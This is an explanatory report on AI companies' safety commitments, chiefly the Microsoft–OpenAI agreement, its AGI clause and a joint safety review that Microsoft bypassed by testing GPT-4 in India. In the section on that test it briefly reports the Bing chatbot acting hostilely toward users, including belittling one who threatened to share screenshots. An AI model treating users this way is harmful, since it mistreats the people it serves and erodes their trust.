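# Corporate AI safety commitments and partnerships: what they bind companies to and what they signal

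## What are corporate AI safety commitments?

On 29 September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended a White House lunch on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) under control. Six other companies signed the resulting one-page accord, but Microsoft did not, as Stan reported in *'This is a start'* (2026).

The accord set no penalties and no timeline, which makes the six signatures hard to interpret and the missing one even harder. It is unclear whether the signers took on anything they could later fail to do, who could hold them to their word, and whether a company that signs cares more about safety than one that attends the lunch and doesn't sign. The same questions apply to nearly every safety promise AI companies have made, including those in Microsoft's own partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

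A safety commitment is a company's statement that it will or will not do something to reduce harm from its AI. The term covers a clause in a supply contract as well as a line in a press release, but not precautions that a company takes without promising them. Many commitments are voluntary in the narrow sense that no law required the company to make them and they carry no penalty of their own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. By October, several American states had passed laws on transparency plans and incident reporting, and Illinois had added safety audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

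### The companies and their models

Model developers train AI models; examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Cloud providers own data centres and rent out computing power, which developers need in enormous amounts to train models and run them for customers. Google is both a developer and a cloud provider. Microsoft, whose cloud business is Azure, is increasingly a developer as well. Sweezy (2026) reported in June, in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, that revised terms with OpenAI had left Microsoft free to compete with it directly.

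The difference matters because a company can only promise things about what it controls. A developer decides how to train a model and when to release it. A cloud provider decides who can use its computers and, if it resells the model, which customers can use that model. Pledges have often blurred this distinction. In 2023 the White House collected one set of promises from companies in quite different businesses. One was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that this promise fits poorly when a signatory largely doesn't develop models. The 2026 accord is similarly loose. It purports to represent those "training and deploying frontier models", but Crowell & Moring point out that few companies train such models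 while many deploy them.

Cloud providers invest in AI developers mostly because developers will spend heavily on computing, and an investor is well placed to sell it to them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the deal made Azure the only cloud OpenAI could run on, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft also became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses. Its total investment later passed $13 billion.

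Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising. The money includes payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported that Microsoft has not published the split. Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI, 24% by then, added a net gain of only $207 million to the quarter's accounts, compared with a loss of $3.1 billion a year earlier.

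These sums matter for safety because a cloud provider is one of the few outside parties with the practical means to stop a reckless developer, as it can shut off the computers the developer uses. A provider that earns a ninth of its revenue from that developer has a strong financial reason not to.

Companies usually apply their safety commitments to frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level changes as new models are released, so a commitment's wording affects which models it covers. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have released its next model without any of the commitments applying to it. Two months later, when eight more companies signed, the White House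 changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more ambitious threshold. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. There is no agreed way to measure this, yet Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement included an AGI clause, under which Microsoft's rights would change once AGI was reached. "Super intelligence" in the title of the 2026 accord refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), although in technical writing it usually means AI far beyond human ability. It is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

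### Four kinds of commitment

Sorting commitments by recipient is useful because the recipient is usually the one with both the standing and the motive to object when a company breaks its promise.

| Recipient | Example | Who can see the text | Who could complain of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company (a contract) | Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI | The two companies; outsiders rely on summaries, filings and leaks | The other company |
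| Fellow members (a coalition) | The Frontier Model Forum | Anyone, for the published aims; members, for internal arrangements | Other members |
| A government (a pledge) | The 2023 White House commitments | Anyone | The government, and critics in public |
| The public (a safety framework) | Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of 2025 | Anyone | Anyone, though few could take it to court |

Contracts are in principle the strongest of these commitments, since a wronged party can ordinarily sue. But contract law mostly gives rights only to the parties. If Microsoft chose to overlook a broken safety term in a contract with OpenAI, or the two companies agreed to delete it, a member of the public later harmed by a model would usually have no say. Outsiders might never learn that this had happened. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but Infobae notes that neither company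 has publicly confirmed even that figure, and a safety term could stay at least as obscure.

In a coalition, companies make their commitments to competitors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body on frontier AI safety, and Wang and colleagues also list Meta and Amazon as members. Rivals may know enough about each other's work to notice a breach, but they may prefer to keep quiet because any of them could commit the next one. Competition law also limits how far rivals can restrain one another. The signers of the 2026 accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

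The 2023 White House commitments included no mechanism for checking compliance, although a pledge to a government is public and anyone can in principle check it. On the day they were announced, Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reported that some of them called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. A pledge can also outlast the administration that asked for it. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments were never undone, and they remain in place under an administration that has its own accord to oversee.

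A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The company writes the document, interprets it and can rewrite it, so an outside complaint has force mainly where the text has misled someone, such as a customer or an investor. Such a complaint has become more likely. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has opened an investigation into possibly unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies.

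The categories overlap in places. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, so a pledge in the third category produced documents in the fourth. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are harder to classify. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted these ten principles for AI developers, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. It isn't clear whether the commitment is to the king, the foundation or the public, and LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is also unclear how binding the principles are.

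### Outcomes, procedures and intentions

The recipient is only half of it. A company can promise an outcome, promise a procedure or state an intention, and the choice of verb often decides whether anyone could ever show a breach. Suppose a developer worries that its model might help someone make chemical weapons. It could write any of the following invented sentences:

- Outcome: "Our model will not give anyone working instructions for making a nerve agent."
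- Procedure: "Before each release an outside laboratory will test the model's knowledge of chemical weapons, and we will publish its findings."
- Intention: "We aim to lead the industry in preventing chemical misuse."

The public can easily check a promise of an outcome, because one leaked conversation could prove it false. Companies seldom make such promises for that reason, since developers cannot foresee everything users will try and even a careful company might break its word through bad luck. A promise to follow a procedure is easier to keep and nearly as easy to check, because the company either ran the test or didn't. But a company could keep that promise and still release a dangerous model, since it doesn't have to act on the findings. A stronger version would include what happens if the test goes badly. It is hard to say what would break a stated intention, because a company that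 tried and failed has kept it, and one that never tried can claim that it did.

A single text can mix firm and weak commitments within a few lines. On 3 December 2026, American officials met the six signers of the White House accord and announced the first deadlines under it. In the White House's wording, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. This commitment sets a procedure and a deadline, so on 1 January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. The wording is weaker for the board committee that is supposed to review compliance. Each company "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027, so a company whose committee first met in March would not have broken the commitment.

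The same statement mentions an outcome, but only as the purpose of the controls. By 31 December the companies are to announce a process for putting in controls meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The deadline applies only to the announcement, so a developer could meet every deadline even if its model broke into a stranger's network in February. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. It seems fairer to call them specific, which is still an improvement on the September text.

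The 2023 commitments were closer to statements of intention. Under the seventh, "companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", along with advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues wanted to score companies on all eight commitments but found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough. They had to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including four for the seventh, and then decide what published evidence would count as a yes. Because the researchers had to supply these criteria themselves, a company that scores poorly can dispute them.

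A commitment's wording can be firm or loose regardless of who receives it. A contract may require only "reasonable efforts", while a public framework may name the test, the threshold and the executive who signs off. To judge a commitment, one needs to know who received it and what exactly would count as breaking it.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- September 2016: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI, an early industry coalition.
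- 2019: Microsoft invests its first $1 billion in OpenAI.
- 2021: Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body to review powerful models before release.
- July 2023: Seven companies make the first White House commitments, and four of them found the Frontier Model Forum.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- October 2025: OpenAI restructures as a public benefit corporation and commits to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
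- April 2026: A new agreement with Microsoft leaves OpenAI free to use other cloud providers.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces the first deadlines under the accord.
- December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles.

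## What has the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required on safety?

The agreement has required very little on safety that an outsider could check. Its oldest safety term is the AGI clause, which originally denied Microsoft any rights to AGI. Revisions in October 2025 and April 2026 gave Microsoft those rights and removed most of the clause's other effects. The October revision also added safety wording, but the companies published no test for applying it.

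The companies' summaries of the agreement can omit important terms. On 28 October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. On an earnings call the next day, Nadella said they would last "until AGI or through 2030", according to Microsoft's transcript. Exclusivity would therefore end after 2030 even if nobody had built AGI. The companies left out a date that investors would care about, so they may also have left out details of the safety terms.

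### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from OpenAI's post of 22 July 2019 onward. In that post, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing, and that building a product to earn it would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

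The safeguard was the limit to "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft would get that technology, and OpenAI would keep AGI, which its charter committed it to making benefit all of humanity. OpenAI would also decide when it had achieved AGI, and as Sweezy describes the old deal, Microsoft could have lost access the moment OpenAI declared that it had. But the 2019 wording covered only what Microsoft would receive, so it didn't stop OpenAI from selling AGI or licensing it to someone else.

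Willison points out that the charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract. The companies' 2023 agreement apparently used a profit threshold. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, in a passage Willison reproduces, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and the agreement itself was undisclosed, so its exact wording is uncertain.

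The figure makes sense given how OpenAI paid its investors at the time. Ámbito explains that OpenAI's commercial arm, created in 2019, capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Under the reported definition, Microsoft could not lose its licence until OpenAI had a system capable of earning investors everything they were due.

Profit is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Under the profit test, a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon would not count as AGI if few businesses wanted it, while a harmless model that did most of the world's bookkeeping might. The test also relied partly on a forecast, because it was based on the profits a system was capable of generating, and a forecast of $100 billion is easy to dispute.

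In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft, and he returned within days under a largely new board. OpenAI then gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Microsoft's representative could attend board meetings, which might have helped the company learn of a safety problem early, but the seat gave Microsoft no power to stop a release. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, and said that the new board's progress had made it unnecessary.

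### The October 2025 agreement

On 11 September 2025 the companies announced a non-binding memorandum on the future of their partnership. In a three-sentence statement, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI described their work as "grounded in our shared commitment to safety", a phrase too vague for any conduct to clearly breach. The binding agreement followed on 28 October, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 concessions, by the count of the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI made these concessions to the states, not to Microsoft.

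Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake worth about $135 billion, but the companies announced no veto over releases or other safety power to go with it. By then Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Microsoft includes its share of OpenAI's profits and losses in its own results, so a costly safety delay at OpenAI would hurt Microsoft as a shareholder as well as a supplier.

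OpenAI (2025) published the new terms as a list of short points, four of which concern safety: the expert panel, the guardrails on post-AGI models, the compute thresholds and the criteria for open-weight models.

### The expert panel

Under the October terms, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had achieved AGI; an independent expert panel would have to verify its declaration. TechRadar considered this arguably one of the most important changes to the contract.

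Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. These changes would favour OpenAI, so it had a reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that.

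The opposite mistake, in which a company builds a dangerously capable system and doesn't say so, is more worrying for safety. The panel could not have helped, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration. The published terms also listed no safety consequences of a positive ruling, such as requiring OpenAI to pause, run more tests or inform a government.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies counted models meant only for internal use or research among these methods, so a ruling before then that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to unreleased models just as they became most powerful. Fewer companies could then have misused or leaked the models, but fewer could have noticed problems with them.

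The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition or timeline. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* went further and argued that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision themselves. This is a little too strong, since an independent panel could have ruled against either company. But outsiders could not judge the panel's independence without knowing who appointed and paid its members.

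The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the contract defined AGI, but they kept the definition private. They also didn't say what would happen if one of them ignored the procedure. If OpenAI had stopped its payments before the panel ruled, Microsoft could presumably have sued for the money. It is less clear who would have sued if OpenAI had failed to make a declaration it should have made.

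### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

The October agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also greatly expanded those rights by including, for the first time, models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is the announcement's only explicit mention of safety, and the companies did not describe the guardrails.

The companies did not say who judges what is appropriate. OpenAI might be able to withhold a model until Microsoft installed the protections OpenAI asked for, Microsoft might decide for its own products, or the two might have to agree. It is also unclear whether the phrase sets a condition. If it does, Microsoft could lose access to a model by failing to protect it properly. If it only describes how the companies expect to behave, such a failure would have no consequences.

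The published terms don't include a test either. A guardrail could be a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, a limit on which customers can use a model, or security that stops thieves from copying its weights. Outsiders could assess a clause that, for example, barred Microsoft from offering a post-AGI model until a named laboratory had tested it against an agreed list of attacks and OpenAI had approved the results in writing. The full contract may well contain something like this.

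### Compute thresholds and open-weight models

The October agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", where compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The companies said only that the thresholds were significantly larger than the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

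They gave no number or unit. They also didn't say whether a threshold was a ceiling or a point where extra duties began, or what would happen if Microsoft crossed it without permission. Microsoft runs its own data centres, so OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's records to detect a breach.

Limiting compute can be a reasonable safety measure, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable and developers can measure compute before they know what a finished model can do. But this limit didn't cover models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's technology, which could be just as dangerous. It also applied only until OpenAI declared AGI, when the danger would presumably be growing. These gaps are easier to explain if the main purpose was to stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own methods. Microsoft has since shown that it can build models more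 independently. Sweezy reports that the company trained MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model, from scratch, without deriving it from any other company's model.

The October terms also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models "that meet requisite capability criteria". Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, so a rule that stopped the most dangerous models from being released this way would be valuable.

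The companies didn't say whether the criteria set a maximum or a minimum level of capability, which capabilities counted or who would apply them. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want a maximum, since customers are less likely to pay for a model through Azure if they can download a similar one for free. A commercial limit could still make the public safer, but Microsoft could waive it whenever the business case changed. Suing after a breach would achieve little for safety, because the model would remain on thousands of computers even if a court awarded Microsoft damages.

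### From "unchanged" to "independent of technology progress"

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. It also published a joint statement with Microsoft that day (OpenAI, 2026). The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged, and that the day's announcements did not alter any of the terms of their agreement they had shared in October, which would include the guardrail wording.

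Two months later the companies amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total would now be capped. Sweezy gives the cap as $38 billion and cites an estimate that it would save OpenAI $97 billion at its current growth rate. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

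The announcement doesn't mention AGI at all. Willison concluded, "as far as I can tell", that the words about technology progress meant the AGI clause was dead, and he noted that the technology site The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Their case is strong once one goes through what AGI would previously have changed:

- Microsoft would have lost access to new models under the original deal, but since October 2025 its licence had covered post-AGI models.
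- Microsoft's exclusive rights would have ended with AGI. The companies ended them in April without waiting for it.
- OpenAI's payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. They now continue until 2030 or until they reach the cap.
- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research methods if AGI came before 2030. The companies did not mention these rights in April.

On any reasonable reading, the financial part of the clause therefore no longer has any effect. It is unclear whether the definition of AGI still matters for research methods and for the compute thresholds, which applied only until OpenAI declared AGI.

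The April amendment also weakened Microsoft's practical hold over OpenAI as its computing supplier, though the companies didn't present it that way. In October 2025 Microsoft had already given up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing contracts before a rival could. In April it agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI now has a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon and a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle, according to Sweezy, as well as deals with Google and CoreWeave. If Microsoft refused to host a model it considered unsafe, OpenAI could offer it elsewhere.

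### Do the panel and the guardrails survive?

The companies' announcements don't make clear whether the panel and the guardrails still exist. They called the April document an amendment, and terms that an amendment doesn't change ordinarily stay in force, so both could remain. But they also said they wanted to simplify the agreement, and the panel has so little left to decide that it would be an obvious thing to remove.

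Nadella's comments after the amendment don't settle whether safety conditions apply. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, he said Microsoft had a frontier model "royalty-free, with all the IP rights" until 2032 and "we fully plan to exploit it". He mentioned no conditions in that answer, but he was telling investors what Microsoft had gained, and one wouldn't expect a chief executive to list safety conditions there even if they existed.

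Microsoft's filings do little to clarify the agreement's safety terms. When Microsoft (2025) reported the October agreement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, it attached the companies' blog post, so the filing contains the same undefined phrases. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, refers to a "long-term strategic partnership with OpenAI" in its passage on strategic alliances, but that passage mentions neither the panel nor the guardrails. It does warn that partners may end or renegotiate arrangements early, and that Microsoft has limited ability to control them.

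OpenAI has given investors a similar warning. According to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, a document OpenAI shared with them says that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. An OpenAI spokesperson called this standard legal language, but the companies have changed their contract repeatedly. The April amendment was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The companies can change a safety term in such a contract whenever they both agree to.

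A stock-market listing might eventually show which terms remain. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator in June 2026. A company that goes public in the United States normally has to file its most important contracts, but it can often black out sensitive passages, so the filings might not reveal the test for "appropriate" guardrails.

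### Safeguard or bargaining term?

One could read the AGI clause as a genuine attempt to keep AGI out of commercial hands. On this reading, OpenAI needed a rich company's computers to build AGI but did not want that company to own it, so it offered to license only the technology that came before. The 2019 wording fits this account well, as does the cap on investors' profits, since anything AGI earned above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined this ending with OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, saying goodbye and going back to working for humanity.

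The clause could also have given OpenAI some influence over Microsoft before AGI arrived. If Microsoft thought it might soon lose its licence, it would have had a reason to stay on good terms with the board that made the decision. It might then have listened more carefully if the board had objected to how it was using a powerful model.

But the later history is much more consistent with the exclusion of AGI being a bargaining term than a safeguard. The reported 2023 definition measured AGI by investors' profits. In October 2025 Microsoft obtained rights to post-AGI models in a deal that also gave OpenAI its support for restructuring and more freedom to work with others. In April 2026 the companies replaced the remaining uncertainty over AGI with fixed dates and a cap on payments. If they had valued the exclusion as a safeguard, they would probably have announced a substantial protection to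 replace it, but they announced only the phrase about guardrails.

This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere in 2019. Microsoft's $1 billion investment was small compared with its later ones, and OpenAI gave up little by promising to withhold AGI while AGI seemed distant. As the partnership grew, Microsoft's products came to depend on technology it could lose under that promise, so it had a strong reason to negotiate the promise away. OpenAI had a reason to concede because it needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. I suspect any safety term would come under similar pressure if one party stood to lose billions by it and no outsider had to approve a change.

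The end of the clause may let OpenAI describe its models with less distortion. While so much money depended on the word AGI, OpenAI had a reason to claim it early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it, which made both companies less reliable judges of what the models could do. However, if OpenAI announced that it had built AGI, no published term of the agreement would clearly require either company to do anything differently.

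### The clauses and their present status

| Date | Wording in brief | Function | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI licenses "pre-AGI technologies" | Safety: kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence | Ended in October 2025, when the licence came to include post-AGI models |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit (reported) | Commercial: protected investors' returns | Unknown; the companies have not published their definition |
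| 2023–2024 | Microsoft has a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board | Oversight, without power to block decisions | Ended in July 2024 |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel verifies OpenAI's declaration of AGI | Mainly commercial: protected Microsoft from an early declaration | In force in February 2026; absent from the April announcement |
| October 2025 | Microsoft has rights to post-AGI models through 2032 "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Commercial right with an undefined safety term | Licence continues; status of the guardrail wording unclear |
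| October 2025 | Compute thresholds apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Possibly safety; more clearly protection from a competitor | Unclear; absent from the April announcement |
| October 2025 | OpenAI may release open-weight models that meet capability criteria | Could serve either purpose | Unclear; absent from the April announcement |
| October 2025 | Microsoft has rights to research methods until verified AGI or through 2030 | Commercial, with an effect on access to unreleased models | Unclear; absent from the April announcement |
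| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive | Commercial | In force through 2032 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" | Commercial: removed AGI's effect on payments | In force through 2030, up to a cap |

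## Did the two companies' joint safety review work?

The joint review did not work reliably. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2021 to review powerful models together before releasing them, and they reviewed several, including GPT-4. But in 2022 Microsoft gave users in India a version of GPT-4 before the joint review took place. When a former OpenAI employee revealed this in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and later admitted it. Neither company has reported any penalty.

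The companies had promised to follow a procedure here, unlike in the 2025 wording about "appropriate safety guardrails", so outsiders can say with some confidence that Microsoft didn't follow it.

### How the review was supposed to work

Microsoft described the review to the British government in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a joint body called the Deployment Safety Board carried it out. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required a review. It worked roughly as follows:

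1. The companies together defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine.
2. Teams from the companies prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These could cover adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by third parties "as appropriate".
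3. The board reviewed the model, which included finding out what it was capable of.
4. Microsoft then ran a separate review of its own on the finished product, where it could add protections such as content filters and measure their effect.

The second trigger was a sensible addition because a developer may test a model carefully and then hand it to a partner that gives it new instructions, connects it to the internet and offers it to millions of people. A review of only OpenAI's own releases would not have covered what the partner did.

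The companies have not published the board's thresholds, its members' names, its voting rules or the records of any review. It is unclear whether the board could stop a release. Microsoft wrote that the thresholds triggered a "review", which might produce only advice. OpenAI used a stronger word in a letter to several senators on 31 July 2024, saying the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, quoted that sentence in a letter to Sam Altman a week later, when the board's processes were three years old. They asked him what the threshold was, how the board made decisions, who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto.

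### The test in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in Bing with users in India by late 2022. Futurism reported that some of them complained about its behaviour on the company's support forum in November, more than two months before the Western launch. When a user named Gupta threatened to share screenshots of a hostile exchange, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt", according to Fortune (2023).

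The chatbot behaved similarly after its public launch in February 2023, most famously towards Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may well be true, but Microsoft had already received complaints from real users. Semafor criticised the company at the time for not initially disclosing the Indian test or what it had learned from it.

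These reports were about a rude chatbot, and none of them mentioned a missed safety review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made that allegation public in June 2024, when he spoke to the New York Times. In the NZ Herald's version of the article, he said he had been told that Microsoft tested the model without the board's approval. He added that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

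Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft disputed his account. Company spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft later reversed its denial about the Indian tests. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the admission to April 2026, but Warren and Trahan mentioned it in August 2024, so Microsoft must have made it by then.

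In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Called by Musk's lawyers, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her testimony supports the central part of Kokotajlo's account, and Microsoft no longer denies that part.

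Campbell also said that the model itself did not present a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because OpenAI needed safety processes that it knew people were following reliably as the technology became more powerful. Her focus on the precedent seems right, even though an insulting chatbot is not a catastrophe. One purpose of the review was to find out what a model could do, and Microsoft decided to go ahead without the result. A company that skips reviews when models seem harmless may also skip the review of a dangerous model that it has misjudged.

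The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. According to Madhyamam's summary, the magazine reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

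These accounts agree that Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval, but they differ on some details:

- Kokotajlo said the board found out from reports of strange behaviour. If OpenAI had advised against the test, some of its staff must have known about the plan beforehand. Both could be true if those people didn't tell the board.
- Madhyamam adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time. This is hard to square with OpenAI having advised against it, unless "leadership" means the company's directors.
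- Shaw credited the approval of early 2023 to a predecessor of the board. Yet Microsoft had told the British government that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that it had used them for GPT-4. The companies may simply have renamed or reorganised the body, but they haven't explained the difference.

Microsoft's account to the British government describes "extensive red teaming" (adversarial testing) with OpenAI and several rounds of product testing before a limited preview of Bing's chatbot. All of this may be true, but the passage gave British officials no reason to suspect that Microsoft had tested the model on Indian users before the joint review.

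### What Altman told colleagues about approvals

OpenAI's directors had reason to doubt what they heard about the joint safety board's decisions. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The same account says that Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

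Those details come from journalists. Toner's reported testimony at the trial was more general. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she described a pattern of poor candour. McCauley also spoke generally in a recorded deposition, saying the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. It reported that she also listed lies and resistance to oversight among the directors' concerns.

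Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition shown to the jury that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Murati had compared Altman's statement with what Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, was saying. She testified that the two "were not the same thing" and called this a "misalignment" between the men, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. "Misalignment" could mean a misunderstanding, but her "no" makes that less likely. The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

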